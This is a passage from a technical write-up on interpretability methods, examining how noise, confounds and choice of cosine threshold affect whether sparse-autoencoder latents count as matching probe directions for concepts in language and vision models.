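The ceiling is an estimate, and dividing a cosine by a very low ceiling magnifies the estimate's error. The halves must also be independent. If near-copies of the same prompt appear in both, the halves share errors and the ceiling comes out too high. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* when they tested probes on held-out data, because each of their 768 patients appeared in many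 versions of a prompt. They kept all the activations for one patient in the same part of the data, and a split into halves can follow the same rule. The square rule is only a rough guide for logistic probes, because the number of examples changes the effective penalty and therefore the direction the probe is estimating.

### Confounded labels

Splitting the data can't reveal errors that both halves share. One source of such errors is correlated concepts, which the difference in means mixes together, as in the earlier example. Suppose half of the positives for "about law" are formal but only 10% of the negatives are. If the directions for law and formality are orthogonal unit vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, the difference in means is again $v_1 + 0.4\,v_2$, and its cosine with $v_1$ is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.4^2}$, or 0.93. More examples of the same sort make the estimate more precise but don't move it closer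 to $v_1$.

One such confound lowers the cosine only slightly, but several add up. With ten orthogonal confounds, each 40 percentage points more common in one class than in the other, the cosine falls to 0.62. Stronger confounds also lower it more. If formality shifts activations twice as far as law does, it alone lowers the cosine to 0.78.

The widest-margin separator avoided such a confound in the earlier noise-free example. With noisy activations, a logistic probe may put weight on formality because it helps predict the label. Choosing negatives that are formal as often as the positives removes this problem for both probes, but researchers can balance only the confounds they have thought of.

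Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can detect a concept using only confounds. For each concept, they trained an ordinary logistic probe and collected 50 images that it wrongly classified as containing the concept. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the concept. Although none of its training images contained the concept, the second probe detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes (guessing would give 50%). The two probes for a concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, while the ordinary probes for two related concepts, sink and toilet, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

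The cosine of 0.62 probably overstates the role of confounds. The false positives are images that the first probe scored highly, so training on them tends to reproduce that probe's direction, including its random errors. The 74% accuracy is harder to explain this way because it was measured on new images. Another test also supports a role for confounds. When the researchers pasted the objects onto random backgrounds, accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for logistic probes and from 80% to 54% for difference-in-means probes, though some of the drop may be because pasted images look unnatural.

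Logistic probes became more accurate as the training set grew, while difference-in-means probes hardly changed. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since one picture of a horse on a beach barely moves the mean of a hundred pictures of horses on grass, whereas a logistic probe can give that picture more weight. Difference-in-means probes for different concepts also had more in common, with an average cosine of 0.21 compared with 0.09 for logistic probes. A shared component like this makes one latent more likely to be the best match for several concepts.

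### Redundant directions

Even with plenty of clean data, one concept can have several accurate probes whose directions are at right angles to each other. The standard demonstration is iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced to remove information such as gender from representations. The method trains a linear classifier, removes the component of every activation along the classifier's direction, and trains a new classifier on what remains. The new classifier often still predicts the property better than chance, so these steps are repeated until a new classifier no longer can. Each new direction has a cosine similarity of exactly 0 with all the earlier ones.

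Ying and colleagues used the method to look for directions that separate true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained on several datasets together, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction, ethics and the model's own deceptive behaviour. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset, and the next four orthogonal directions also did well on all of them. Any of the five could have served as a truth probe, but a latent that pointed exactly along one would have a cosine similarity of 0 with the other four.

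If new probes still work after earlier probe directions are removed, that doesn't prove that the model represents the concept several times. In the two-feature example, only $v_1$ encodes feature 1. Removing the separator (0.8, -0.6) leaves one coordinate, along (0.6, 0.8). The negatives have values 0 and 1 on it, and the positives have values 0.6 and 1.6, so a threshold of 0.3 still classifies three of the four points correctly. The second probe works because the first one didn't point along $v_1$, so removing it left part of $v_1$ behind. For the same reason, if a weakly penalised probe has a cosine of 0.3 with the difference in means, removing the probe's direction leaves that difference 95% as long as before.

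If the difference in means is removed instead, the two classes have the same mean. The formula for the logistic probe then shows that $w = 0$ is the best solution, so no further probe can be trained. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) confirms this in experiments on gender in word embeddings, where one projection along the difference in means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. The number of successful rounds therefore depends partly on which classifier is removed each time. This number matters less for a cosine match than the fact that accurate probes can be orthogonal, whether the model has several truth directions or only one.

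### How closely accurate probes agree

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), Wehner and Fritz trained ten logistic probes to detect toxic responses by Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google. All ten used the same layer and the same penalised method, but each had its own 500 training examples. The mean cosine similarity between pairs of probe directions was 0.25, with a range of about 0.17 to 0.33. Even so, after ordinary fine-tuning of the model, such probes scored a toxic response higher than a harmless one about 96% of the time.

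If the ten directions scatter at random around a common one, the square rule puts each at a cosine of about 0.5 from it. No latent could then be expected to match a typical probe much better than that. Averaging is a simple remedy. For $k$ unit-length directions with a mean pairwise cosine $c$, the average has a cosine with the common direction of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,c}{1 + (k-1)\,c}}$$

For ten probes and $c = 0.25$, this is 0.88. One could also train a single probe on all 5,000 examples.

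Wehner and Fritz suggest that the optimiser may have reached different local minima. Penalised logistic regression has only one minimum for a given dataset, so this can't be the reason if training ran to completion. The random seed can change the result only through the choice of examples, or if training stops early. In an online discussion of probes for refusal (whether a model declines a request), one researcher also reported that probes trained with different seeds had surprisingly low cosine similarity to each other. The researcher attributed this largely to the data, which had only about 120 examples, mostly on cybersecurity.

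Probe directions can differ even more when the probes are trained on different datasets. Ying and colleagues trained separate truth probes on definitions and on empirical facts. The definitions probe ranked a true empirical statement above a false one 99% of the time, yet the cosine between the two directions was close to zero, as it was for most pairs of datasets. They attribute this to the activations having 8,192 dimensions but varying appreciably in fewer than about a hundred. Two probes can therefore have different weights on the other dimensions with almost no effect on their scores.

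A two-dimensional example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The probes (1, 5) and (1, -5) then give almost identical scores (correlation 0.995), even though they point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity -0.92).

Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

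$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while ordinary cosine explained 56%. That isn't very surprising, since a probe whose scores track those of an accurate probe should also be accurate. But it suggests that much of the disagreement measured by ordinary cosine comes from dimensions that hardly affect classification. A stronger penalty would shrink the weights on those dimensions, which may be why the penalty mattered for the Qwen result.

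Low agreement can also mean that a probe has failed. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compares probes trained on different kinds of images for the same concept. For orientation, the cosine was at most 0.20, but those probes couldn't reliably distinguish the orientations. A cosine between two probes is therefore hard to interpret without their accuracies.

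### When the directions do agree

These may be hard cases, and the directions may agree closely for a well-sampled concept with balanced labels. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of the chat model Llama 2-7B. Braun computed the steering vector by averaging the differences in activations between cases with the behaviour and cases without it. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences lined up more closely with the steering vector.

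Such alignment, even when weak, also makes the mean depend less on which examples are sampled. If the individual differences had equal lengths and a mean pairwise cosine of 0.1, the mean of 100 of them would have a cosine of 0.96 with their common direction, by the averaging formula above. Pairing probably helps too, because whatever the two prompts have in common cancels out.

This kind of agreement may hold only for one way of writing the prompts. Braun also compared seven types of training prompt for the same behaviours, and the resulting vectors steered about equally well but pointed in distinct directions. A researcher who uses only one type could find a stable direction and a high split-half ceiling, but might get a different cosine with the same latent after rewording the prompts.

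The split-half cosine measures sampling noise. Refitting with penalties a hundred times stronger and weaker shows whether the regularisation matters, and a second dataset with different wording and negatives can expose confounds present in both halves of the first. These checks take little compute compared with training a dictionary. If the cosine between the probe and its best-matching latent varies by only a few hundredths across all of them, the researcher can treat it as a property of the concept and the latent. If it ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, reporting that range is less misleading than reporting a single value.

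## How the threshold decides which concepts count as present

Researchers who compare latents with concept directions have used match thresholds from 0.025 to 0.90, and sometimes none. The thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes and partly because the same cosine similarity is much more likely to arise by chance in a tiny model than in a large one.

### Thresholds in use

| Task | Threshold | What passing means | Reason for the value |
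|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a latent for each first letter (Chanin and colleagues) | none | every letter gets its best match | one or two latents stood out for most letters |
| Measuring absorption (Chanin and colleagues) | 0.025 | the latent can count as absorbing the letter | middle of a range that should give the same results |
| GPT-2-small census (Bal) | 0.5 | the concept counts as found | the probe only approximates the true direction |
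| Synthetic model (Bal) | 0.90 | the feature counts as found | described as standard |

The threshold of 0.025 exists mainly to save compute, by removing latents that clearly don't point along the probe direction before researchers run slow ablation experiments. Chanin and colleagues expected nearly any value between 0 and 0.05 to work "identically well" and chose the middle. They treated the other thresholds in their absorption measure the same way. For example, an absorbing latent's ablation effect has to exceed the next-largest effect by at least 1, and they thought any value from 0.5 to 3 would do. These ranges indicate how much the exact values matter, but they come from looking at typical cases and not from a full set of repeated measurements.

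Bal uses two thresholds to decide whether a concept counts as present. A lower one for GPT-2-small makes sense, since noise in a probe lowers its cosine similarity with even a latent that matches the concept perfectly. But he doesn't estimate the amount of noise, so the study doesn't show that 0.5 is the right value.

Cosine thresholds can also be used to filter out redundant latents. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build small classifiers from a few latents of a sparse autoencoder. For text, they discard a candidate latent if its decoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with that of a latent they have already selected. They use this filter because their text dictionaries are very large, and turn it off for images. Since the threshold applies to similarity between latents, it can't be used to decide how closely a latent should match a probe.

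In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues also compared latents with each other, to find which latents in a larger dictionary had no counterpart in a smaller one. After exploring the data, they set different thresholds for the two models, 0.7 for GPT-2-small and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B, even though the task was the same.

### "Starts with S" at five thresholds

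Latent 6510 is the main "starts with S" latent in one Gemma Scope dictionary. Its decoder cosine with the probe is about five times the 0.12 of latent 1085, which fires on "short". That makes it roughly 0.6, or between 0.54 and 0.66 allowing for rounding in the ratio.

| Threshold | Latent 6510 (about 0.6) | Latent 1085 (0.12) | "Starts with S" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | passes | passes | present |
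| 0.1 | passes | passes | present |
| 0.5 | passes | fails | present |
| 0.7 | fails | fails | absent |
| 0.9 | fails | fails | absent |

At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, the dictionary counts as having no latent for words starting with S, even though latent 6510 identifies these words with an F1 of 0.81. That would be hard to defend, since the latent is useful and easy to find.

A threshold of 0.1 causes the opposite problem. If we deleted latent 6510 from the dictionary, latent 1085 would still pass, so the concept would still count as present even though latent 1085 responds only to variants of one word. Any threshold between about 0.15 and 0.5 gives a sensible answer for this concept, but we can't tell from one concept whether that range works for others. The range also depends on the probe, because a noisier probe would lower both cosines.

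### Cosines expected by chance

A natural minimum for any threshold is the cosine that an unrelated latent would reach by luck. To estimate it, suppose the latents were random directions. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed probe is then one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation

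$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Activations of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between a random latent and the probe direction has a standard deviation of 0.021. The absorption threshold of 0.025 is 1.2 standard deviations above zero, so about 11.5% of random latents would pass it, or nearly 1,900 in a dictionary of 16,384. This is acceptable for a first filter, because it removes almost nine in ten unrelated latents and ablation then tests the rest. The threshold is weaker in Qwen2 0.5B, which Chanin and colleagues also studied. Its activations have 896 dimensions, so about 23% of random latents would pass.

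The matching test uses the highest cosine in the whole dictionary, and the highest of many random values can be well above a typical one. If a single random latent passes a threshold with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $m$ latents passes is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

The next table applies this to three settings, ignoring the sign of the cosine. The typical best match is the median over all probes.

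| Setting | Dimensions | Latents | Typical best match | Exceeded by 1 probe in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic model | 8 | 128 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2-small | 768 | 24,576 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

To let through only one random match in 20, the threshold would have to be 0.92 in the synthetic model but 0.10 in Gemma-2-2B. The number of dimensions causes most of this difference. Quadrupling the size of the Gemma dictionary would raise the typical best match only from 0.085 to 0.092.

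The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12, but fewer than one in 10,000 random dictionaries of this size would contain a latent with a cosine that high. A cosine of 0.05, at the lower end of what Chanin and colleagues found for absorbing latents, is much less informative, since about 130 latents in a random dictionary would exceed it.

In the synthetic model, chance alone produces a noticeable share of successes at a threshold of 0.90. One random direction in 8 dimensions has an unsigned cosine of at least 0.90 with a given feature about 0.094% of the time. With 128 random latents, at least one reaches 0.90 for about 11% of features, or about 6% if the sign counts. The degraded dictionary in Bal's first experiment recovered 11% of features on average, the same share expected from 128 random vectors.

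That agreement may be a coincidence, since the re-run recovered 18 of 22 features, when chance would give two or three. Still, the chance level affects how we should read Bal's other results. TopK autoencoders that kept 9 latents per input recovered 23% of features, those that kept 6 recovered 53%, and those that kept 4 recovered all of them. If features without a real match pass 11% of the time, we can correct the share for chance:

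$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\text{share} - 0.11}{1 - 0.11}$$

The correction reduces 23% to about 13% and 53% to about 47%, and leaves 100% unchanged.

### Why real dictionaries differ from random ones

These chance levels are calculated for random directions, but trained latents are not random. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both probes and latents tend to point along the directions with more variation, which makes high cosines between unrelated vectors more common. In the extreme case where all probes and latents lay within the same 100 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random latents would typically have a cosine of about 0.40 instead of 0.09, and a threshold of 0.3 would pass almost every concept. Real models are probably somewhere between these two cases.

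Leask and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2-small and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B, which happen to scale like the typical cosine similarity between random directions, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions. Gemma-2-2B has three times as many dimensions as GPT-2-small, and 0.7 divided by the square root of 3 is 0.40. But the number of dimensions may not be why the thresholds differ, because both are far above the chance level for their model and the dictionaries also differ in size and training.

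The same cosine may also be weaker evidence in a poor dictionary, where researchers most need a reliable test. In the re-run of his synthetic experiment, Bal compared the cosine with the specificity of ablation, which is how much removing a latent affected its own feature compared with the others. Among matched latents that fired, the correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.86 in the good dictionary and 0.47 in the degraded one. The samples were small, with 21 and 18 pairs, so the pattern might not hold more widely.

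### Shuffling the labels

A researcher can measure the chance level for a particular model and dictionary instead of calculating it. The method is a standard permutation test:

1. Keep the stored activations for a concept but assign the positive and negative labels at random.
2. Train a probe on the shuffled labels in exactly the same way as the real one.
3. Record its highest cosine with any latent.
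4. Repeat this a few hundred times and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the shuffled probes exceed.

Shuffled probes are a fairer comparison than random directions because they come from the same activations as the real probe and share its tendency to point along high-variance directions. Difference-in-means probes need little extra compute, since each shuffle only requires new averages. Logistic probes take longer because each shuffle needs a new fit. Neither Bal nor Chanin and colleagues set their thresholds this way.

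Shuffling the labels could also help explain why latent 14149 is the best match for eight unrelated concepts in the GPT-2 census. If the latent is often the best match for shuffled labels too, noise in the probes is the likely cause of the collisions. If it rarely is, the eight concepts probably share something real, either in their meaning or in how Bal worded the prompts.

Testing many concepts requires a stricter significance level. With 83 concepts and a 5% level, about four would pass even if the dictionary had no relevant latents. A researcher could divide the level by 83, to about 0.06%, to keep the chance of any false pass near 5%. Estimating a probability that small takes several thousand shuffles. Sixteen prompts can be split into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways, so the small samples in the census would be just about large enough.

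A more serious limitation is that beating shuffled labels is a low standard. It shows that the labels are related to the latent's direction, but the relation could be weak or come from a confound such as formality or sentence length. With plenty of data, a latent with a cosine of 0.12 could pass easily, as latent 1085 probably would. A stricter test compares the latent with probes for other real concepts. A latent for astronomy should have a clearly higher cosine with the astronomy probe than with probes for law or beekeeping, and a latent that matches all the probes equally well would fail.

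### Dividing by the highest possible score

Shuffling gives a lower limit for the threshold, and the split-half ceiling estimates the cosine a perfect latent would have with a noisy probe. Dividing each concept's best cosine by its ceiling allows a fairer comparison between concepts with good and bad probes.

The probes' ceiling on cosine similarity could matter a lot in the GPT-2 census. If that ceiling were typically 0.5, only about half of the concepts would count as present at Bal's threshold, even if the dictionary had a perfect latent for every concept.

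Dividing by the ceiling also raises the scores of chance matches. With a ceiling of 0.5, a random best match of 0.15 becomes 0.30, so anyone setting a threshold for the divided score has to account for this increase. The method also needs enough labelled examples to split into halves, and it can produce scores above 1 when the ceiling is too low.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses a similar upper limit for scores based on when latents fire. It compares how well latents match human-annotated concepts with how well a supervised linear probe does on the same image embeddings. Latents from every type of autoencoder scored well below the probe, so they captured only part of the information in the embeddings.

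The same study adjusts its scores for dictionary size so that small and large dictionaries can be compared fairly. Even after this adjustment, the best size depended on the type of autoencoder. One type scored best with 512 latents and another with 256. For JumpReLU, the best size also depended on the matching rule. When several latents could match a concept together, the score rose steadily from 256 to 4,096 latents, but when each concept had to match a single latent, it slowly fell. This disagreement comes from requiring a single latent, so choosing a good threshold would not resolve it.

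### Tuning the threshold on confirmed latents

We can also choose the threshold that best predicts something we care about more than the cosine. Leask and colleagues checked their thresholds this way. They already knew which latents from the larger dictionary improved the smaller one's reconstruction, so they plotted an ROC curve, which shows how many latents each possible threshold correctly includes and how many it wrongly includes.

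To set the threshold, a researcher could take a set of concepts with probes, encode the labelled examples, and record whether the latent that best matches each probe fires on the positive examples and not on the negative ones. The researcher would then choose the cosine similarity that best separates the latents that pass from those that fail.

Tuning the threshold against firing results connects it to behaviour, but requires both successes and failures. First letters would be a poor choice because most letters have an obvious latent, so they provide few failures. A threshold tuned on one kind of concept may also not work for another, since the probes for "law" and "starts with L" can differ in noise and confounds. Once the researcher has encoded the examples, the firing results already show whether those concepts are present, so the tuned threshold helps only when there are too many other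 concepts to check individually or when checking each one takes too much work.

A good cosine threshold might be lower than expected. Choi and colleagues compared three dictionaries trained from different random starts. One latent had decoder cosines of only 0.65 and 0.79 with its counterparts in the other two, yet the texts that most activated each of the three latents showed the same pattern. A threshold of 0.7 would have accepted one counterpart and rejected the other. However, this comparison was between latents, not between latents and probe directions, and a similar pattern in the top texts doesn't guarantee that two latents behave alike on weaker examples.

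*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) used activation differences instead of cosine similarity with a probe to check whether two types of sparse autoencoder had learned obvious concepts. It ranked latents by their mean activation on prompts with the concept minus their mean on prompts without it, then ablated the top latents together and measured the effect on both sets of prompts. For Python code and French text, both autoencoders had a latent that fired strongly on the concept and not otherwise. Removing up to ten of the top latents had almost no effect on unrelated prompts. The autoencoders differed only in averages over many tasks. A count of obvious concepts would have been the same for both at any threshold.

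### Comparing the best latent with the next one

A threshold can also apply to the gap between the highest and second-highest cosines. If one latent has a cosine of 0.4 and all others are below 0.1, the match is probably more meaningful than one where fifty latents have cosines around 0.4. Using this gap requires no extra data or compute, because the matching test already calculates every cosine.

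Using the gap can reverse a judgement based on the cosine alone. In the earlier two-feature example with an overlap of 0.9, the widest-margin separator's best match falls below a threshold of 0.5, but its gap is 0.44, compared with 0.1 for the difference in means.

The main problem is that a dictionary can represent a concept with two good latents, such as separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L. The gap between their cosine similarities with the probe could be small, which would make the letter look absent because the dictionary represents it in more detail. Measuring the gap from the best latent to the third-best would fix this case, but not one where the concept is split across three latents. A researcher could first merge near-duplicates, as Stammer and colleagues do with their filter, but the lowercase and uppercase latents may not be similar enough to merge, and merging needs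 its own threshold.

### Plotting the share at every threshold

A researcher can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the share of concepts that pass at every value from 0 to 1. Bal recommends reporting results for real models at several thresholds and layers, although his own census uses only one of each.

Which of two dictionaries covers more concepts can depend on the threshold, so plotting coverage against the threshold can reveal differences that a single threshold would not. Suppose every concept's best match in dictionary A has a cosine similarity of 0.6, while in dictionary B the best match is 0.9 for half the concepts and 0.3 for the other half. At a threshold of 0.5, A covers 100% of concepts and B covers 50%. At 0.7, A covers none and B still covers 50%.

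Reducing the curve to the area under it would lose this information again. If all best matches are between 0 and 1, the area is simply their average:

$$\int_0^1 \text{share}(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \max_j \cos(p_c, v_j)$$

The average is 0.6 for both dictionaries, although A has a moderate match for every concept and B has excellent matches for half and poor matches for the rest.

The curve is also less sensitive to tiny changes, such as the rounding differences that moved one of Bal's synthetic features across the threshold. A second curve for shuffled labels would show how much of the share at each threshold could come from noise.

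For GPT-2-small, the published share is 7 of 83 concepts at a threshold of 0.5. If most of the other 76 had best matches around 0.45, a slightly lower threshold would count most of the concepts as present. If most were around 0.2, they would be close to the chance level of 0.15, and lowering the threshold would mainly add false matches. Plotting the share of matched concepts at each threshold would distinguish these cases without new measurements. The plot wouldn't show which individual concepts to treat as present, so a researcher who needs a list would still have to choose a threshold or test the latents directly.
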